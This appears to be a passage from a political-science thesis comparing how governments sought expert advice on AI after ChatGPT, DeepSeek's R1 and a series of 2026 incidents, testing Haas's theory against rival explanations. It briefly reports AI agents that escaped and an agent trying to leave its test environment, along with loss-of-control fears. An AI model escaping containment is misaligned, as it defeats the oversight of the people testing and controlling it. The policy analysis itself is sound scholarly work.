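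Experts drafted the statement that company heads signed in 2023, which Meta's leaders did not sign, but Meta's chief executive drafted the 2026 text himself. According to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026), the country was further from governing AI than it had been a few years earlier. That is true of federal rules, since Biden's reporting requirements are gone, but less true of officials' actions, since they had just forced one company to withdraw its models and persuaded another to delay a release.

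Trump also said he might set up a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he named no members. If he appoints independent safety researchers and gives them power over releases, the conclusion about the White House will have to change.

### The midterms and the House caucus

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November and will take control in January 2027. Trump can still veto any AI bill they pass.

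On 19 November, 26 members of the House, seven of them Republicans, announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reports that the founders cited the Hugging Face breach and said Congress needed to "better understand these risks". They named loss of control among the dangers, and pointed to midterm polling in which more than half of voters considered AI a major issue and 43 per cent trusted neither party to manage it. They plan to invite independent experts, developers and officials to brief them.

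The House caucus follows Haas's sequence more closely than any other American response. After a shock, politicians admitted that they did not understand the problem and looked for advice. But the founders are only 6 per cent of the House, a caucus cannot pass a law, and they want "targeted" measures that will not endanger innovation. Their interest gives experts potential access, but the experts will have influence only if their advice changes a bill.

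### Whom did officials consult?

Security agencies and companies had the most influence in Washington in 2026. The June order gave the main tasks to the NSA, CISA and the Treasury. Sacks took the industry's objections to Trump in May, and Zuckerberg wrote the September accord. TechCentral.ie describes a White House divided into camps. It places Wiles and Bessent in the middle and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, among the "hawks" who feared that criminals or China would misuse the technology.

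Safety researchers were involved less directly. Amodei, who shares many of their fears, met Bessent, and NIST's testing office uses some of their methods. But the White House had pushed Burns, an alignment researcher, out of that office in April. Reporters learned most of this from officials and executives, so researchers may have given advice that nobody mentioned.

In Britain and the EU, the experts already had colleagues inside government when the agents escaped. The British institute got more money, and the EU's AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. Because the experts had never quite left, neither case is a good test of whether a shock brings them back.

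### ChatGPT, DeepSeek and 2026 compared

| | ChatGPT, 2022–23 | DeepSeek's R1, 2025 | Mythos, the breaches and Coxon, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom did governments consult? | company heads first, then Bengio, Russell, Hogarth's recruits and RAND | mostly investors and companies they already listened to | in Washington, security agencies and company heads |
| What did they adopt? | a British institute, the Bletchley text, Biden's reporting duties | no safety measures; more urgency about investment and chips | voluntary tests for hacking, brief export controls, a one-page accord |
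| Did it last? | the institute has; Trump revoked the duties after less than 15 months | the priority on growth has, though Mythos interrupted it | the export controls lasted 18 days; the rest is too recent to judge |

Leaders looked for advice after all three shocks, but the kind of shock affected whom they asked. ChatGPT was new and confusing, and the British ministry responsible had only one researcher on frontier AI, so it had to recruit outsiders. R1 looked like a competition problem, which investors and industry ministers felt able to judge. Mythos looked like a computer security problem, and the NSA has its own specialists in software flaws.

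This suggests amending Haas's theory to say that a shock helps outside experts when a government has nobody of its own who seems to understand the problem. By 2026, the catastrophic-risk experts had reduced their own advantage by helping governments build testing offices and teaching officials to think about dangerous capabilities. The agencies are less equipped to explain why an AI agent would try to leave its test environment at all. If such incidents continue after companies improve their security, officials may need alignment researchers again.

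### Kalish's thesis on great-power rivalry

Kalish finished his thesis in April 2025, between the Paris summit and the shocks of 2026. He argues that in the United States early openness to safety rules under Biden gave way to political division, pressure to deregulate and a renewed wish to deploy AI for strategic advantage. In China, experts took part in official institutions, but leaders put ideological conformity and national security first. He concludes that states can sideline even a strong network of experts when its aims conflict with their pursuit of power.

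Trump's decision to cancel the order in May 2026 fits this well, since he gave the lead over China as his reason. The EU also fits, since it is not one of the two main contenders and it adopted the strictest rules.

Other evidence fits the rivalry explanation less well. Britain is not one of the rival powers either, yet it still has no law on frontier models. California and New York have passed such laws even though the United States is a rival power, and Chinese scientists have kept their access. In 2026, fears about China's progress also helped to make defence against AI cyberattacks a priority. Klare quotes a former defence official who warned that China might be closer to its own Mythos than many American policymakers hoped. Rivalry seems to limit how much a government will restrain its own companies, but it can also make officials want to know what those companies' models can do.

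### Three rival theories

The political scientist John Kingdon thought that policy changes when three things briefly come together: a problem people notice, a proposal someone has already worked out, and a favourable political mood. Advocates keep their proposals ready for such a *policy window*. This fits the experts' success in 2023, when officials could take definitions and tests from recent papers, and the return in 2026 of testing before release. Kingdon's explanation does not require leaders to learn anything from experts. The next Congress could provide a test of it, because members already have a draft law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), with sections on the testing office, independent verification and protection for whistleblowers. If they pass it almost unchanged after another incident, without much new advice, that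 would favour Kingdon's explanation over Haas's.

Paul Sabatier explained policy by the competition between *advocacy coalitions*, alliances of politicians, officials, researchers, journalists and lobbyists who share basic beliefs and work together for a decade or more. They rarely change those beliefs, and policy shifts mainly when outside events give one coalition more power. The theory fits the fight over SB 1047 and the long campaign over the AI Act, where the experts won alongside consumer and civil rights groups. It fits less well with Altman, who asked for licences in 2023 and whose company opposed a milder bill a year later, and with Bessent, who took up the issue after Mythos. A record of who lobbied on each side from 2023 to 2026 would support Sabatier if it showed that the sides stayed much the same and policy changed only when one of them gained office.

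A more cynical view is that leaders use experts to justify choices they have already made. Haas accepts that this happens, but thinks the experts may still change the policy. Sunak had funded his taskforce before he appointed Hogarth, and his officials published their main risk papers a week before the summit. Macron's government asked its commission how to put France at the forefront of AI, and the commission answered that question. Dated records would support this view if they showed that ministers settled a policy before asking for advice and then ignored any advice that did not fit it. A leader who followed advice despite real political damage would count against it. None of the countries has a clear case of this, though Newsom came close when he signed SB 53 a year after vetoing a stronger bill.

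### Limits of the test

The cases are few and not independent. Half a dozen governments attended the same summits, met the same executives and copied each other's institutes, so the spread of an idea to ten countries should not be counted as ten separate confirmations.

The causes also overlap. Trump took office on the day DeepSeek released R1, and both events pushed American policy in the same direction. Mythos arrived in 2026 during the administration's dispute with Anthropic, so it is hard to tell how much officials were reacting to the model and how much to the company. Several of the verdicts therefore depend on a single episode, such as events in Washington in January 2025 or the Paris summit.

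The experts also helped to create the first shock, with the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement, so it is hard to tell how much of their influence came from events and how much from their own warnings. Coxon's resignation raises the same problem for 2026. A comparison with a country whose leaders saw ChatGPT but never heard the warnings would help, but the warnings made news all over the world within days.
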